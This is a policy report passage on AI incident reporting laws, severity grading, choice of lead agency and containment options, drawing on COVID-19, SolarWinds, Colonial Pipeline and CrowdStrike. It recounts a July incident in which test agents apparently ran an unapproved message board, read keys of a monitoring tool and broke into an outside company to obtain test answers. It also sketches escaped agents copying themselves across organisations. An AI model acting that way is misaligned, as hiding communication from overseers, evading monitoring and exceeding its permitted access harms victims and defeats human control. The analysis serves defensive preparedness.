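California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident". All three define it identically, as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, observe. The definition, which Counsel Stack reproduces from the California statute, covers four kinds of event:

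1. Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without permission, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
2. A "catastrophic risk" results in harm. The law reserves this term for risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must have helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.
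3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

The European Union's AI Act has its own list of what counts as a serious incident, and a code of practice sets exact deadlines for the companies that sign it. The main American cyber rules are the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) and a 2023 SEC rule.

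| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Required content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, a suitable authority such as the police | Date, why the event qualifies, a short description, whether it involved internal use |
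| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incident, or facts that support a reasonable belief in one | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | New office in the Department of Financial Services; in the 24-hour case, a suitable authority | The same four items |
| Illinois SB 315, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | State Emergency Management Agency and attorney general | Little more than a date and a summary |
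| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | "Without undue delay" | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Relevant information and possible corrective measures |
| EU code of practice, for signatories | As in the Act, plus serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | As in the Act | Events, harm and response so far; later a final report with causes |
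| CIRCIA, once CISA's final rule takes effect | Substantial cyber incident at a covered critical infrastructure company; ransom payment | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours after payment | CISA | Affected systems, methods and flaws used, anything known about the attacker |
| SEC rule | Cyber incident that a listed company judges material | Four business days after that judgement | The public, through a stock market filing | Nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the company |

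New York's reporting rule is better than California's. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), the governor first proposed California's terms, which give a company 15 days and require it to report only incidents that have definitely taken place, but legislators won the shorter deadline and the "reasonable belief" clause. The final text, which the New York State Senate publishes, allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also requires each large developer to name three contacts, which could save officials hours during an incident.

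A report to a state may not reach the federal government. California's SB 53, as published on Counsel Stack, allows state officials to pass reports to the federal government but does not require it. Officials must review reports from developers, but they can choose whether to review reports from the public, which could include a victim. CalMatters (2025) reported that the public cannot obtain incident reports through records requests. California and New York can both accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule, but Covino and colleagues found no federal requirement to report on internal models or incidents.

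CIRCIA covers only certain companies in critical infrastructure, and AI does not have its own sector. An August 2026 report urged the government to create an AI sector with CISA as its lead agency, according to *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026).

### Applying these rules to the July attack

Only California's law was in force in July 2026. Arnold and Llerena compared the attack with the definition that all three states share, and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it. Nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the fourth category, which covers models that deceive their developer, could apply. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, but in July the public could not tell whether they had tried to hide anything. The exemption for tests probably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure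 hacking skill, not to elicit an attack on a real company. The requirement of "materially increased catastrophic risk" is the hardest to meet, because stealing test answers is very different from causing mass injury.

The reviews published in August somewhat strengthen the case for deception, since the agents had run an unapproved message board and read keys belonging to OpenAI's monitoring tool. They provide less evidence that the last condition was met, so a company's lawyers could still defend a decision not to report.

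The European code fits these events better because it lists cybersecurity breaches separately. But the Act's duties apply to models on the EU market, and OpenAI did not plan to release its prototype. CIRCIA requires the victim to report, so at best CISA would have learned that someone had hacked Hugging Face. The SEC's rule applies to listed companies, and neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face was listed.

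If the state laws had all been in force and had covered the attack, their deadlines would have run from 20 July, when OpenAI found the connection. New York's would have fallen on 23 July, ten days after the attack ended, and California's on 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI's public announcement. A different trigger would have mattered much more. OpenAI's staff found the agents' message board on 27 June, so if the law had covered agents that break the limits of a test, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 30 June, eleven days before the break-in at Hugging Face. An early report would have helped only if the staff had judged the event reportable and an official had acted on the report.

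The official might not have learned much from it. Arnold and Llerena list what people needed to know about the attack, including how hard the test environment was to escape, whether any harm was continuing, and when OpenAI planned to restart its tests. None of these is among the four items that California and New York require.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives federal officials a way to examine new models but no way to hear about incidents. The NSA decides which models have advanced enough hacking abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners. The order also sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing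 software flaws, and it states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing.

The 30-day period counts back from a planned release, so it never starts for a model that a company intends only for its own use. Developers can ask the NSA to classify a model still under development, and this might have brought OpenAI's prototype to the government's attention, but only if OpenAI had asked. Even then, officials would have learned about the model's capabilities, and somebody would still have had to tell them about its actions.

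The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies other possible gaps. Major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, and the review may be too short. It also notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse.

The White House asked for incident reports only in October, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, reports that this episode prompted the first action of the president's new Super Intelligence Force. The task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). There was no settled process for reporting when it made this demand, and it then put Emil Michael,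 a Pentagon under secretary, in charge of designing one.

### The first reports of COVID-19

The beginning of the COVID-19 pandemic shows how a reporting system can fail when a new threat appears. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built an online system through which hospitals could report unexplained pneumonia directly to Beijing. On 27 December 2019, a Wuhan hospital alerted local disease-control officials to several strange cases. But The New York Times reported the following March that hospitals had let local officials decide what to enter in the national system, and that these officials had withheld information. The World Health Organization (WHO) learned of the outbreak on 31 December from an email list for disease outbreaks and a notice on a city website, which reported 27 cases. On 1 January, the WHO asked China for details. International rules require a first reply within 24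 hours, but China did not reply until 3 January, by which time it had 44 cases.

Officials missed far more cases because of the case definition, the written criteria for counting a patient, than because of these delays. Officials in Wuhan first looked for severe pneumonia in people with a link to one seafood market. The city's count stayed at 41 for several days in mid-January. On 13 January Thailand confirmed a case in a traveller from Wuhan who had not been to that market.

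Natsuko Imai and colleagues at Imperial College London used cases found abroad to estimate how many cases officials in Wuhan had missed. By 17 January other countries had found three. Wuhan's airport served about 19 million people, of whom some 3,300 flew abroad each day, and an infected person had about ten days to travel before anyone detected the illness. Each case therefore had about a 1 in 576 chance of turning up abroad (10 × 3,300 ÷ 19 million). Three such cases implied roughly 1,700 in Wuhan, about forty times the official figure. The uncertainty range ran from about 400 to 4,500, and even the low end was ten times the official count.

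China repeatedly revised its definition of a COVID-19 case. Tim Tsang and colleagues later estimated that three of the early revisions each increased the share of infections that officials counted by a factor of between 2.8 and 7.1. They also estimated that China would have confirmed about 232,000 cases by 20 February 2020, rather than 55,508, if it had used the fifth version from the start and had enough tests.

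Experts who had the reports could still disagree about what they meant. The WHO's emergency committee on COVID-19 met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and split almost evenly on whether to advise declaring an international emergency. Some members thought it was too early, given the "restrictive and binary nature" of the declaration. By the time the WHO declared the emergency on 30 January, its count of confirmed cases had risen from 581 on 23 January to 7,818.

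In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) began shipping its own test to state laboratories in the first week of February. Within days, many found that the kits gave positive results on samples containing no virus. The CDC's scientists later traced the fault to contamination in one component and a design flaw in another. The laboratories got a workaround only on 26 February. Until then, most had no other test, because federal rules made it hard for them to use their own. South Korea had approved a company's test on 4 February, the same day American regulators authorised the CDC's.

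With few Covid-19 tests available, the CDC largely restricted them to people who had symptoms and had either travelled from China or been close to a known case. On 19 February a hospital in Sacramento admitted a very ill woman who met neither condition. Its doctors said they asked for a test at once and had to wait until the 23rd, though the CDC denied refusing. Her result came back positive on 26 February, making her the country's first confirmed case with no known source, and the CDC widened its criteria the next day. In April, post-mortem tests showed that a woman near San Jose had died of the disease on 6 February.

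The restriction made sense as a way to ration tests, but it meant that doctors would almost never find a patient who had caught the virus from an unknown person in America. Officials then took the absence of such patients as a sign that the virus was not spreading. A narrow case definition can keep surveillance from finding the cases that would show the definition is too narrow.

The state AI laws could mislead officials in the same way. If there are *N* incidents in a year, the legal definition covers a fraction *c* of them, and companies report each covered incident with probability *r*, then the chance that the agency receives no reports is (1 − *cr*)ᴺ, assuming the incidents are independent. With 20 incidents, 5 per cent coverage and 80 per cent reporting, that chance is 0.96²⁰, or 44 per cent. These numbers are invented, but a year without reports would be weak evidence that nothing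 had happened.

AI incidents should be easier to find than infections in one respect, because developers can search their logs. But they have to know what to search for, and a company that searches harder will have more to report.

### What to report, and when

An early report will often contain mistakes. On 16 July, Hugging Face wrongly suggested that somebody had deliberately turned a model against it, but it correctly said that AI agents had carried out the attack, which would have been enough information to start phoning developers. Arnold and Llerena suggest that laws could ask for a simple notice first and a full report after the event. This is sensible, and both California and New York already let companies amend a report. Arnold and Llerena also think that events like the July attack may allow slower reporting. That would be risky while agents were still active, as they were on 16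 July, and officials could not have known that day that the agents were only trying to get test answers.

Fixed thresholds are easy to check and hard to dispute, but by the time an incident has caused 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, the problem is obvious without a report. Judgement can catch more unusual events, but it can also fail, as when OpenAI's on-call staff saw no need to stop the test in June. A law could combine the two by listing a few events that companies must always report, even if they cause no harm, and adding a "reasonable belief" clause for the rest. Stolen weights, an agent that enters an outside system without permission and an agent that disables its own monitoring would be good candidates for the list. Arnold and Llerena would also let an agency change which events must be reported as people learn which ones matter.

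Compulsory reporting is more contested. At a panel in August, Arnold said that voluntary reports from AI companies "have proven insufficient", according to LawAI (2026). Ortega (2025) had already proposed a compulsory scheme in *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats*, but it covered incidents after deployment and so could have missed July's prototype. In November, the White House task force instead urged agencies to give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that report cyber incidents and vulnerabilities voluntarily and in good faith, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). But federal agencies cannot promise that a customer or a state attorney general will not sue.

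Aviation uses both mandatory and confidential reporting. American aircraft operators must report accidents immediately, while pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to a system that NASA has run since 1976. NASA took it on because pilots did not trust the regulator that could punish them. NASA removes names from the reports, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot reports within ten days. Governments could treat AI the same way, by legally requiring reports of serious incidents and protecting people who report near misses.

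Low reporting thresholds could overwhelm the agencies that receive the reports. NIST, NSA and CISA expect AI agents to find and exploit security weaknesses frequently, so a large developer might record thousands of near misses a year. American financial institutions face penalties for reporting too little suspicious activity and almost none for reporting too much. Together they file more than four million reports a year, and investigators follow up on only a small share. New York's fines could encourage AI developers to over-report too.

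But agencies do not have to treat all reports alike. Companies could send immediate notice of the few events on the fixed list and combine the rest into periodic summaries, which Arnold and Llerena favour partly because they cost less. Even 2,000 individual notices a year, at an hour each, would take little more than one person's working time. Investigating the serious ones would take far more time, so the agency would need staff who can identify them. Without such staff, a higher reporting threshold would reduce the agency's workload but would not help it recognise an emergency.

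### Signs that a reporting channel is failing

Someone who runs or audits a reporting channel can watch for several warning signs:

- Officials keep learning of incidents from journalists, victims or company announcements.
- Companies report promptly after discovery, but discovery comes months after the event, as with the false tip in Philadelphia.
- Every report describes harm, and nobody reports a near miss.
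- A developer that runs huge numbers of agents reports nothing, while smaller ones report regularly.
- A second source, such as an outside evaluator or a foreign government, finds incidents that the channel missed, as Thailand did in January 2020.
- Companies spend days debating whether an event meets the definition before they tell anyone about it.
- People who send reports get no questions back.
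- Several agencies each hold part of the story and none has passed it on. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists information sharing and unclear responsibilities among the matters that still need work.

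## Grading the incident and naming who leads

When a report of an AI incident reaches Washington, officials have to decide how serious it is and who will run the response. They have no settled procedure for AI control incidents, so they would probably start with the one for major cyber incidents.

### The procedure for major cyber incidents

President Obama created the procedure in July 2016 with Presidential Policy Directive 41 (PPD-41), the *Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (White House, 2016). PPD-41 defines a cyber incident as an event on or through a computer network that jeopardises computers, the systems they control or the information they hold. This definition doesn't require a human attacker, so it includes an AI agent that breaks into a company's server. It might not include an agent that uses legitimate access to make an unauthorised payment. A cyber incident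 is "significant" if it is likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety.

The directive divides the federal response into three "lines of effort", which run at the same time. A different government body, called the lead agency, is in charge of each.

| Line of effort | Lead agency | Main tasks |
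|---|---|---|
| Threat response | FBI | Collect evidence, identify who is responsible, find other victims, disrupt the attacker |
| Asset response | CISA | Help victims protect their systems, fix flaws, warn others at risk |
| Intelligence support | Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Analyse the threat and identify what the government does not know |

A private victim manages its own business during the incident. The defence secretary and the director of national intelligence handle attacks on military and intelligence networks, according to the White House's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016).

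For a significant incident, the National Security Council (NSC), which coordinates security policy for the president, can set up a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, and any two of the main agencies can also request one. The group brings together the lead agencies and can include companies and foreign governments. It has no authority over its members, and each agency keeps control of its own staff. A standing White House committee, the Cyber Response Group, sets policy and settles disputes. More than a dozen agencies normally attend, including the CIA, the Treasury and the Department of Commerce.

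None of the lines of effort puts anyone in charge of dealing with the developer. Officials might treat the developer as a victim. In July, OpenAI's agents took over part of OpenAI's own network, so the company could have counted as an "affected entity". Under PPD-41, officials should generally let affected entities decide when to notify other companies and the public. Officials can depart from this when a significant federal interest is at stake, but they would first have to realise that the company they were deferring to was running the attacker.

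### A national plan still in draft

The 2016 National Cyber Incident Response Plan is supposed to explain how this works in practice. CISA (2023) announced a revision to reflect changes in policy and cyber operations, then released a draft in December 2024 and took comments until 14 February 2025. It does not appear to have adopted a final version, so officials have only the 2016 plan and a draft with no formal force. Matthews, in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*, still called the revision a draft in late 2026.

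CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024) lists the decisions that officials will face and who makes them. It is explicitly not a step-by-step manual, and it leaves the procedures to individual agencies. It covers only the cyber part of an incident. If an attack shuts down a hospital, a separate emergency system deals with the patients.

The draft uses a six-level severity scale to decide how much of the government to involve. The descriptions below follow Matthews.

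| Level | Colour | Meaning | Effect under the draft plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | White | Unconfirmed or insignificant | Plan does not apply |
| 1 | Green | Unlikely to have wider consequences | Plan does not apply |
| 2 | Yellow | Could have wider consequences | Some coordination, as needed |
| 3 | Orange | Expected to have a measurable impact on security, safety or the economy | "Significant" incident; normally the full plan |
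| 4 | Red | Expected to have significant consequences | As level 3 |
| 5 | Black | Imminent threat to essential infrastructure, government stability or American lives | As level 3 |

The agencies in the Cyber Response Group set the level by consensus, and the NSC decides if they disagree. The scale leaves considerable room for disagreement. *Categorizing and Assessing Disruptive Cyber Events* (2019), from CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, criticised PPD-41 for providing no standard way to rank incidents and for failing to distinguish important types. CISA calls the scale a qualitative baseline for discussion.

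### How the procedure worked for SolarWinds

The response to the SolarWinds breach shows the full procedure in use. SolarWinds is a Texas company whose software many federal agencies used to manage their networks. Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into the company as early as January 2019 and used its software to enter several agencies. FireEye, a private security firm, not the government, discovered the breach in December 2020 while investigating an attack on its own systems.

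The response then moved fairly quickly. On 13 December, CISA issued an emergency directive telling federal agencies how to protect themselves, and on 16 December the NSC activated a coordination group, according to *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response* by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The group ran for four months. In March 2021, the government set up another group for a separate attack on Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email system.

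The groups were good at working out how far the attacks had spread. The worst-case estimate for SolarWinds was 16,800 compromised organisations outside the government. The FBI and the Justice Department narrowed this to fewer than 100 that the Russians had actually targeted and exploited, according to the White House's *Statement by Deputy National Security Advisor for Cyber and Emerging Technology* (2021). Responders could then concentrate on under 1 per cent of the original list. The Exchange group involved companies more closely, and Microsoft produced a tool that let victims apply the main fix with one click. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022) also found that one central forum improved coordination among the agencies and with companies.

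However, agencies were often slow to share information and found it difficult, and some had kept too few records for investigators to use. Classifying the incident was also a problem. Under a separate law, federal agencies must report a "major incident" on their own networks, and any such incident automatically counts as significant under PPD-41. Nineteen agencies did not report SolarWinds as one, according to SC Magazine's *Statutory restrictions hindered federal response to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange*. Two said they had found no compromised systems or data, and 16 gave no explanation. Some of these judgements may have been correct for the individual agency, but if every agency had graded only its own share, nobody would have seen one of the largest espionage operations ever conducted against the government.

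SolarWinds was also well suited to this procedure. It involved a foreign intelligence service, which the FBI and NSA know how to investigate, and a company that clearly counted as a victim. Because the Russians wanted to stay hidden, they had a reason to move carefully that an AI agent might lack.

### Grading one incident three times

Suppose that agents in a developer's internal test escape and look for more computing power to finish their task. They enter a web-hosting company and begin copying themselves. The number of organisations they have entered doubles every 12 hours, from one at the start to 4 after a day and 1,024 after five days. The example shows what officials might know at each point, though real incidents would not grow so smoothly.

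| Time | What has happened | What officials know | Likely level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 2 | The agents are in one company | The company has reported an intruder on a server, with no sign of lost data | 0 or 1 |
| Hour 24 | They are in four organisations, including a supplier of hospital booking software. The developer's staff have seen an alert but think the test explains it | Two victims have reported intrusions that used the same stolen password. A security firm suspects criminals who want computers to mine cryptocurrency | 2 |
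| Day 5 | They are in about 1,000 organisations | About 130 victims have come forward and several hospitals cannot book patients. The developer has just admitted that its agents are responsible and that it cannot find every copy | 4, perhaps 5 |

Each of these grades is reasonable given the evidence. At hour 2, the national plan does not apply, and an FBI field office might open a file. At hour 24, the agencies would probably share information without forming a coordination group. By day 5, everyone would agree on a high grade, but the incident would probably have become a loss of control. If officials then took three days to set up a coordination group, as they did after CISA's SolarWinds directive, the number of victims would double six times, a 64-fold increase, if the agents could find that many.

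Officials can grade an incident before it does damage, because most levels of the scale refer to what an incident could or probably will do. The problem is how they estimate this. CSIS's *A Cyberattack Severity Classification Framework for the Republic of Korea* explains that the American scale considers the actions that responders have observed, from preparation to actual effects, and the attacker's intended consequence. Officials would give a high grade to a hostile state's access to a power station before the state used it, because they can guess why the state is there. The agents in the example are only trying to get computing power, so even an official who knew their exact goal at hour 24 might grade the incident low, because that goal does not include harming the hospitals. The same would have been true in July of the agents looking for test answers.

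Grading an incident with a number does not necessarily help, because an average can hide one alarming factor. A handbook in the Cyber Policy Portal's database describes a scoring system that takes a weighted average of eight factors, including the type of attacker, how easily victims can recover and the potential impact, to produce a score from 0 to 100. If all the weights were equal, an incident that scored 100 for potential impact and 20 for everything else would get an overall score of (100 + 7 × 20) ÷ 8, or 30.

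It would be safer to grade an AI control incident twice, once on the harm so far and once on what the agents could do before someone stops them, and use the higher grade. The second grade would depend on whether anyone knows where all the copies are running, whether the developer can shut them down, and what other systems they can enter. In the example, this would justify at least level 3 on the first day if officials knew the intruder was an AI agent. They would not know that unless somebody had phoned the main developers and asked them to check their logs, so this call should come before the grading.

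Officials might raise too many false alarms. The worst-case figure for SolarWinds was more than 168 times the number of organisations that the attackers exploited. Agents may also break into systems so often that giving each case a high grade would exhaust responders. Officials could limit this burden by letting the higher grade lapse after 12 hours unless they renewed it. A few unnecessary meetings a month would be worth holding if they meant that the response to a serious incident started several days earlier. If there were a few a day, officials would soon stop attending, and the threshold for the higher grade would have to rise.

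### How a label selects the agency

An incident's grade determines how many people respond, but its category has more effect on what they do. NIST had begun to sort AI incidents into categories before the July attack. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposed one category for attacks on AI systems and another for harm from misuse or malfunction, with a separate programme of work for each. The July attack would count as a malfunction at OpenAI and an ordinary cyberattack at Hugging Face, so two teams could correctly put the same event in different categories and follow different guidance.

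Other labels lead to other agencies. The following table simplifies their habits, and a good official would not be limited by them.

| Label | Who would probably lead | What they usually do first | How this could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | FBI | Preserve evidence and look for a suspect | Nobody asks the developer to stop the agents, because investigators are looking for a person |
| Espionage | FBI and intelligence agencies | Watch the intruder quietly and restrict information | The engineers who could help have no security clearance |
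| Product fault | A consumer regulator or state attorney general, perhaps with NIST's advice | Ask the company for documents and an explanation | The inquiry takes weeks and other victims get no warning |
| Infrastructure failure | CISA and the department responsible for the sector | Restore the service | Staff reconnect machines that the agents can still enter |

The first label given to an incident tends to last. An FBI agent who opens a criminal case has a file number, a supervisor and rules about who may see the evidence. Moving the case to another agency means giving up work and admitting a mistake, and the new agency has to start again. Officials could reduce this problem by recording the label as a guess, with the evidence for it and a time to review it. In July, for example, a note might have read "hacker using an AI model, because Hugging Face thinks so; check with developers by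 tonight".

### Signs that officials have misclassified an incident

Some warning signs are visible from inside the response, even to people who do not know the true cause:

- Two agencies each believe that the other is leading. The easiest test is to ask both for the name of the person in charge.
- Everyone is in contact with the victims, and nobody has spoken to an engineer at an AI developer.
- Investigators are comparing suspects without having established that a person directed the attack.
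- Victims keep repairing their systems and the same intruder keeps returning, which suggests that the source is still running.
- Several agencies have each recorded a minor incident, and nobody has checked whether they are the same one. PPD-41 allows officials to grade related incidents together.
- The level has not changed since the first day, although the number of victims has.

- The people who could shut the system down cannot see the technical evidence because it is classified.

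### Lead departments and COBR in the United Kingdom

The British government tries to decide before an emergency who will lead the response. It assigns each main type of emergency to a Lead Government Department, whose ministers answer for the response. If several departments need to act together, ministers and officials meet in COBR, a crisis committee named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms.

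Cyberattacks have their own grading scale. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) leads the response to a Category 2 attack, one with a serious impact on central government, essential services, the economy or a large part of the population. It works closely with law enforcement, usually the National Crime Agency, and can escalate the matter to COBR. It can also put a victim in touch with the relevant lead department. Local police usually deal with Category 6, which covers attacks on individuals, according to ITPro's *NCSC unveils new cyber attack classification system*.

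The British scale runs in the opposite direction from the American one, with Category 1 meaning a national cyber emergency. If a British official reported a "one" to Washington, an American who heard it as level 1 would mistake the emergency for a minor incident. Allies working on the same AI incident should describe its severity in words.

The British system separates technical advice from political responsibility more clearly than the American one. The NCSC can advise on how to stop an attack while a minister decides what the country should tolerate in the meantime. But British categories, like American ones, depend mainly on impact, so an AI incident could get a low grade until late in its course. Choosing a lead department could also be difficult. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which includes AISI, would be a natural lead for a misbehaving model, but the health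 department would have a strong claim if the model disrupted hospitals, as would the Foreign Office if it came from abroad. COBR is useful because it can bring these departments together without first deciding which has the best claim.

### Choosing a lead for an AI incident

CISA is the most obvious candidate to lead the response in the United States. It works around the clock, knows the companies that run essential services, and already leads on helping victims. In November 2026 it gave its staff guidance on what senior officials need to know about major risks and the agency's ability to respond (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats*). But Geller (2026), in *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan*, described it in October as still recovering from major workforce cuts, and in November it had no permanent director.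 Its emergency directives bind civilian federal agencies but not private developers.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests advanced models, understands the technology better. Its staff are more likely to know what questions to ask and which engineer to call. But CAISI evaluates models and develops guidance, and has little experience running an emergency with dozens of victims. Companies also cooperate with it voluntarily, and some might become more guarded if it took charge of investigating them.

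The NSC staff can summon every agency and settle arguments between them, which neither CISA nor CAISI can do. But the NSC has too few staff to run operations, and in a serious crisis they will have other work. It is also unclear who at the White House would be responsible. The 2016 annex made the president's cybersecurity coordinator, or "an equivalent successor", chairman of the Cyber Response Group. The first Trump administration abolished the coordinator post in 2018, and Congress later created a national cyber director, whose role overlaps with that of the NSC staff. The director, Sean Cairncross, left in November 2026 after clashing with other officials over AI security, according to *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government* (Geller, 2026). The Pentagon's chief information officer replaced him (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pentagon CIO replaces White House cyber director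 Sean Cairncross in major shakeup*), so a procedure that relied on Cairncross's personal contacts would have needed rewriting that week.

A new office could avoid some of these problems. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) proposed a unit that would forecast dangerous capabilities, coordinate departments and alert national security advisers in an emergency. They also recommended written triggers, regular drills and a hotline staffed by people who would recognise an AI emergency. The unit's staff would have a reason to think about AI incidents every day, but they would start without rehearsed routines or trusted contacts in other agencies, which Allison's account suggests take years to build. The president's new Super Intelligence Force could become such an office, though it already has other work and its membership could change with the next president.

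The FBI should keep the criminal investigation but should not be the developer's main contact. Responders need frank answers within minutes, and a company's lawyers will be careful about what engineers tell someone who might later testify against the company. Investigators can collect the evidence later if the company is told early to preserve it.

For now, the most practical choice would be to keep PPD-41 and add a line of effort for the source of the incident. CISA would lead it, with CAISI staff in the same room, and would first establish which model was involved, where it was running and who could stop it. The NSC staff would set the provisional grade and settle disputes. This arrangement would not give CISA the legal power to order a shutdown, which needs its own trigger. It also depends on CISA getting enough staff. Without them, the case for a new office becomes stronger. Whichever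 body the government chooses should lead by default from the first report until the White House names another, so that a disagreement about who is in charge does not leave the developer waiting for a call.

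## Stopping or isolating the system

Whoever leads the response must decide whether and how to contain the AI system. Containment means stopping an incident from spreading, and it can range from slowing a model down to disconnecting whole networks. Private companies hold nearly all the controls. As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed a law designed to let the government order a developer to stop a misbehaving model, so American officials would mostly have to ask companies to act.

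### Containment options, from mildest to most drastic

The speeds below are rough estimates for a company that has prepared. An unprepared one could spend days on any of these steps.

| Option | Who can do it | How fast | What it breaks | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow the system | Developer, or the cloud company that runs the model | Minutes | Users wait and automated work falls behind | Yes, at once |
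| Disable a function, such as internet access | Developer; a customer, for its own agents | Minutes to hours | Products that need the function | Yes |
| Suspend accounts | Developer; any company, for logins to its own systems | Minutes, once staff know which accounts | Work of innocent people who share the account | Yes, though missed work stays missed |
| Revert to an earlier version | Developer; some customers | Hours, if the old version is ready | Products built around the newer version | Yes |
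| Stop the system | Developer, or whoever runs the copy | Minutes for one service, days to find every copy | Everything that depends on it | The service can restart, but unsaved evidence is gone |
| Cut off its computing supply | Cloud company or data-centre operator | Minutes for a rented account, longer for a building | Other customers' work, if they share the machines | Mostly, though a sudden power cut can destroy data |
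| Isolate networks | Network owner or internet provider | Minutes if the owner has divided the network beforehand, otherwise hours or days | Email, payments, remote access and the responders' own tools | Slowly, because staff must check machines before reconnecting them |

The ranking is approximate because the scale of containment matters as much as the method. Disconnecting one rented server would inconvenience hardly anyone, but slowing a model with hundreds of millions of users would disrupt work in many countries.

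Slowing a system mainly gives officials more time to respond. In the earlier example, agents double the number of organisations they have entered every 12 hours. If their spread depends on how fast the model runs, halving its speed would stretch the doubling time to 24 hours, and after five days they would be in 32 organisations instead of 1,024. Slowing the system would not help much if officials feared a single action, such as one large payment.

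Disabling a single function is often a better first step than shutting down the whole system. For example, cutting off agents' internet access stops them from reaching new victims but leaves their files in place for investigators, and customers who use the model for translation may notice nothing. Reverting to an earlier version is risky because the older model may have the same fault. OpenAI's July attack involved two models, and the company ended up shutting down a whole family of them.

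Stopping a system works best when the model runs in one place. An agent consists of a model and an ordinary program that passes the model's decisions to other software. That program may run on a hacked server in another country, but if it must query a model on the developer's computers before each step, the developer can halt every agent at once by refusing those queries. This fails if somebody has copied the model's weights to another machine.

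### When containment does the damage

Colonial Pipeline carries fuel from Texas to New Jersey and in 2021 supplied about 45 per cent of the fuel used on the American East Coast. Shortly before 5 a.m. on 7 May that year, an employee found a ransom note on the company's business network. A control-room supervisor issued a stop-work order to keep the malicious software from reaching the equipment that ran the pipeline. Staff began shutting down the pipeline at 5.55 a.m. and had closed all 5,500 miles of it by 6.10.

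Investigators later found no sign that the criminals had reached that equipment. But the company did not start pumping again until the evening of 12 May, about five and a half days after a shutdown that took 15 minutes. Drivers rushed to fill their tanks, and by 14 May nearly nine in ten petrol stations in Washington had run out of fuel. The company also paid a $4.4 million ransom.

The supervisor's choice was defensible, because nobody knew at 5 a.m. how far the intruders had got, and damage to pumps and valves could have lasted much longer than the shutdown. The company's mistake was failing to make sure beforehand that it could run the pipeline safely with the business network down. An AI developer or a hospital could make the same mistake by never trying to work without a particular model.

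A faulty software update, not an attack, caused the CrowdStrike outage of 2024. CrowdStrike sells software that protects computers from intruders and receives frequent automatic updates. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July it sent out a file that required 21 inputs when the program supplied only 20, and Windows machines that received it crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then, Microsoft estimated, 8.5 million machines had crashed, and many could not stay on long enough to receive the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. By 29 July, about 99 per cent of CrowdStrike's Windows software was back online. Delta Air Lines cancelled some 7,000 flights, and the insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion.

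A developer that switched every customer to an earlier model at once would be taking a risk similar to CrowdStrike's. It could instead send the change to 1 per cent of machines first and watch them for 15 minutes. Doing that would have limited the CrowdStrike crashes to something like 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million. The wait is usually worthwhile unless agents are doing serious harm by the minute.

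A government order can also go further than officials intended. In June 2026, after Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and another Anthropic model, Mythos 5. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* reports that Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Officials would have learned about this limitation if they had called Anthropic's engineers before issuing the order. The department lifted the controls later that month.

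### CISA's advice on faster containment

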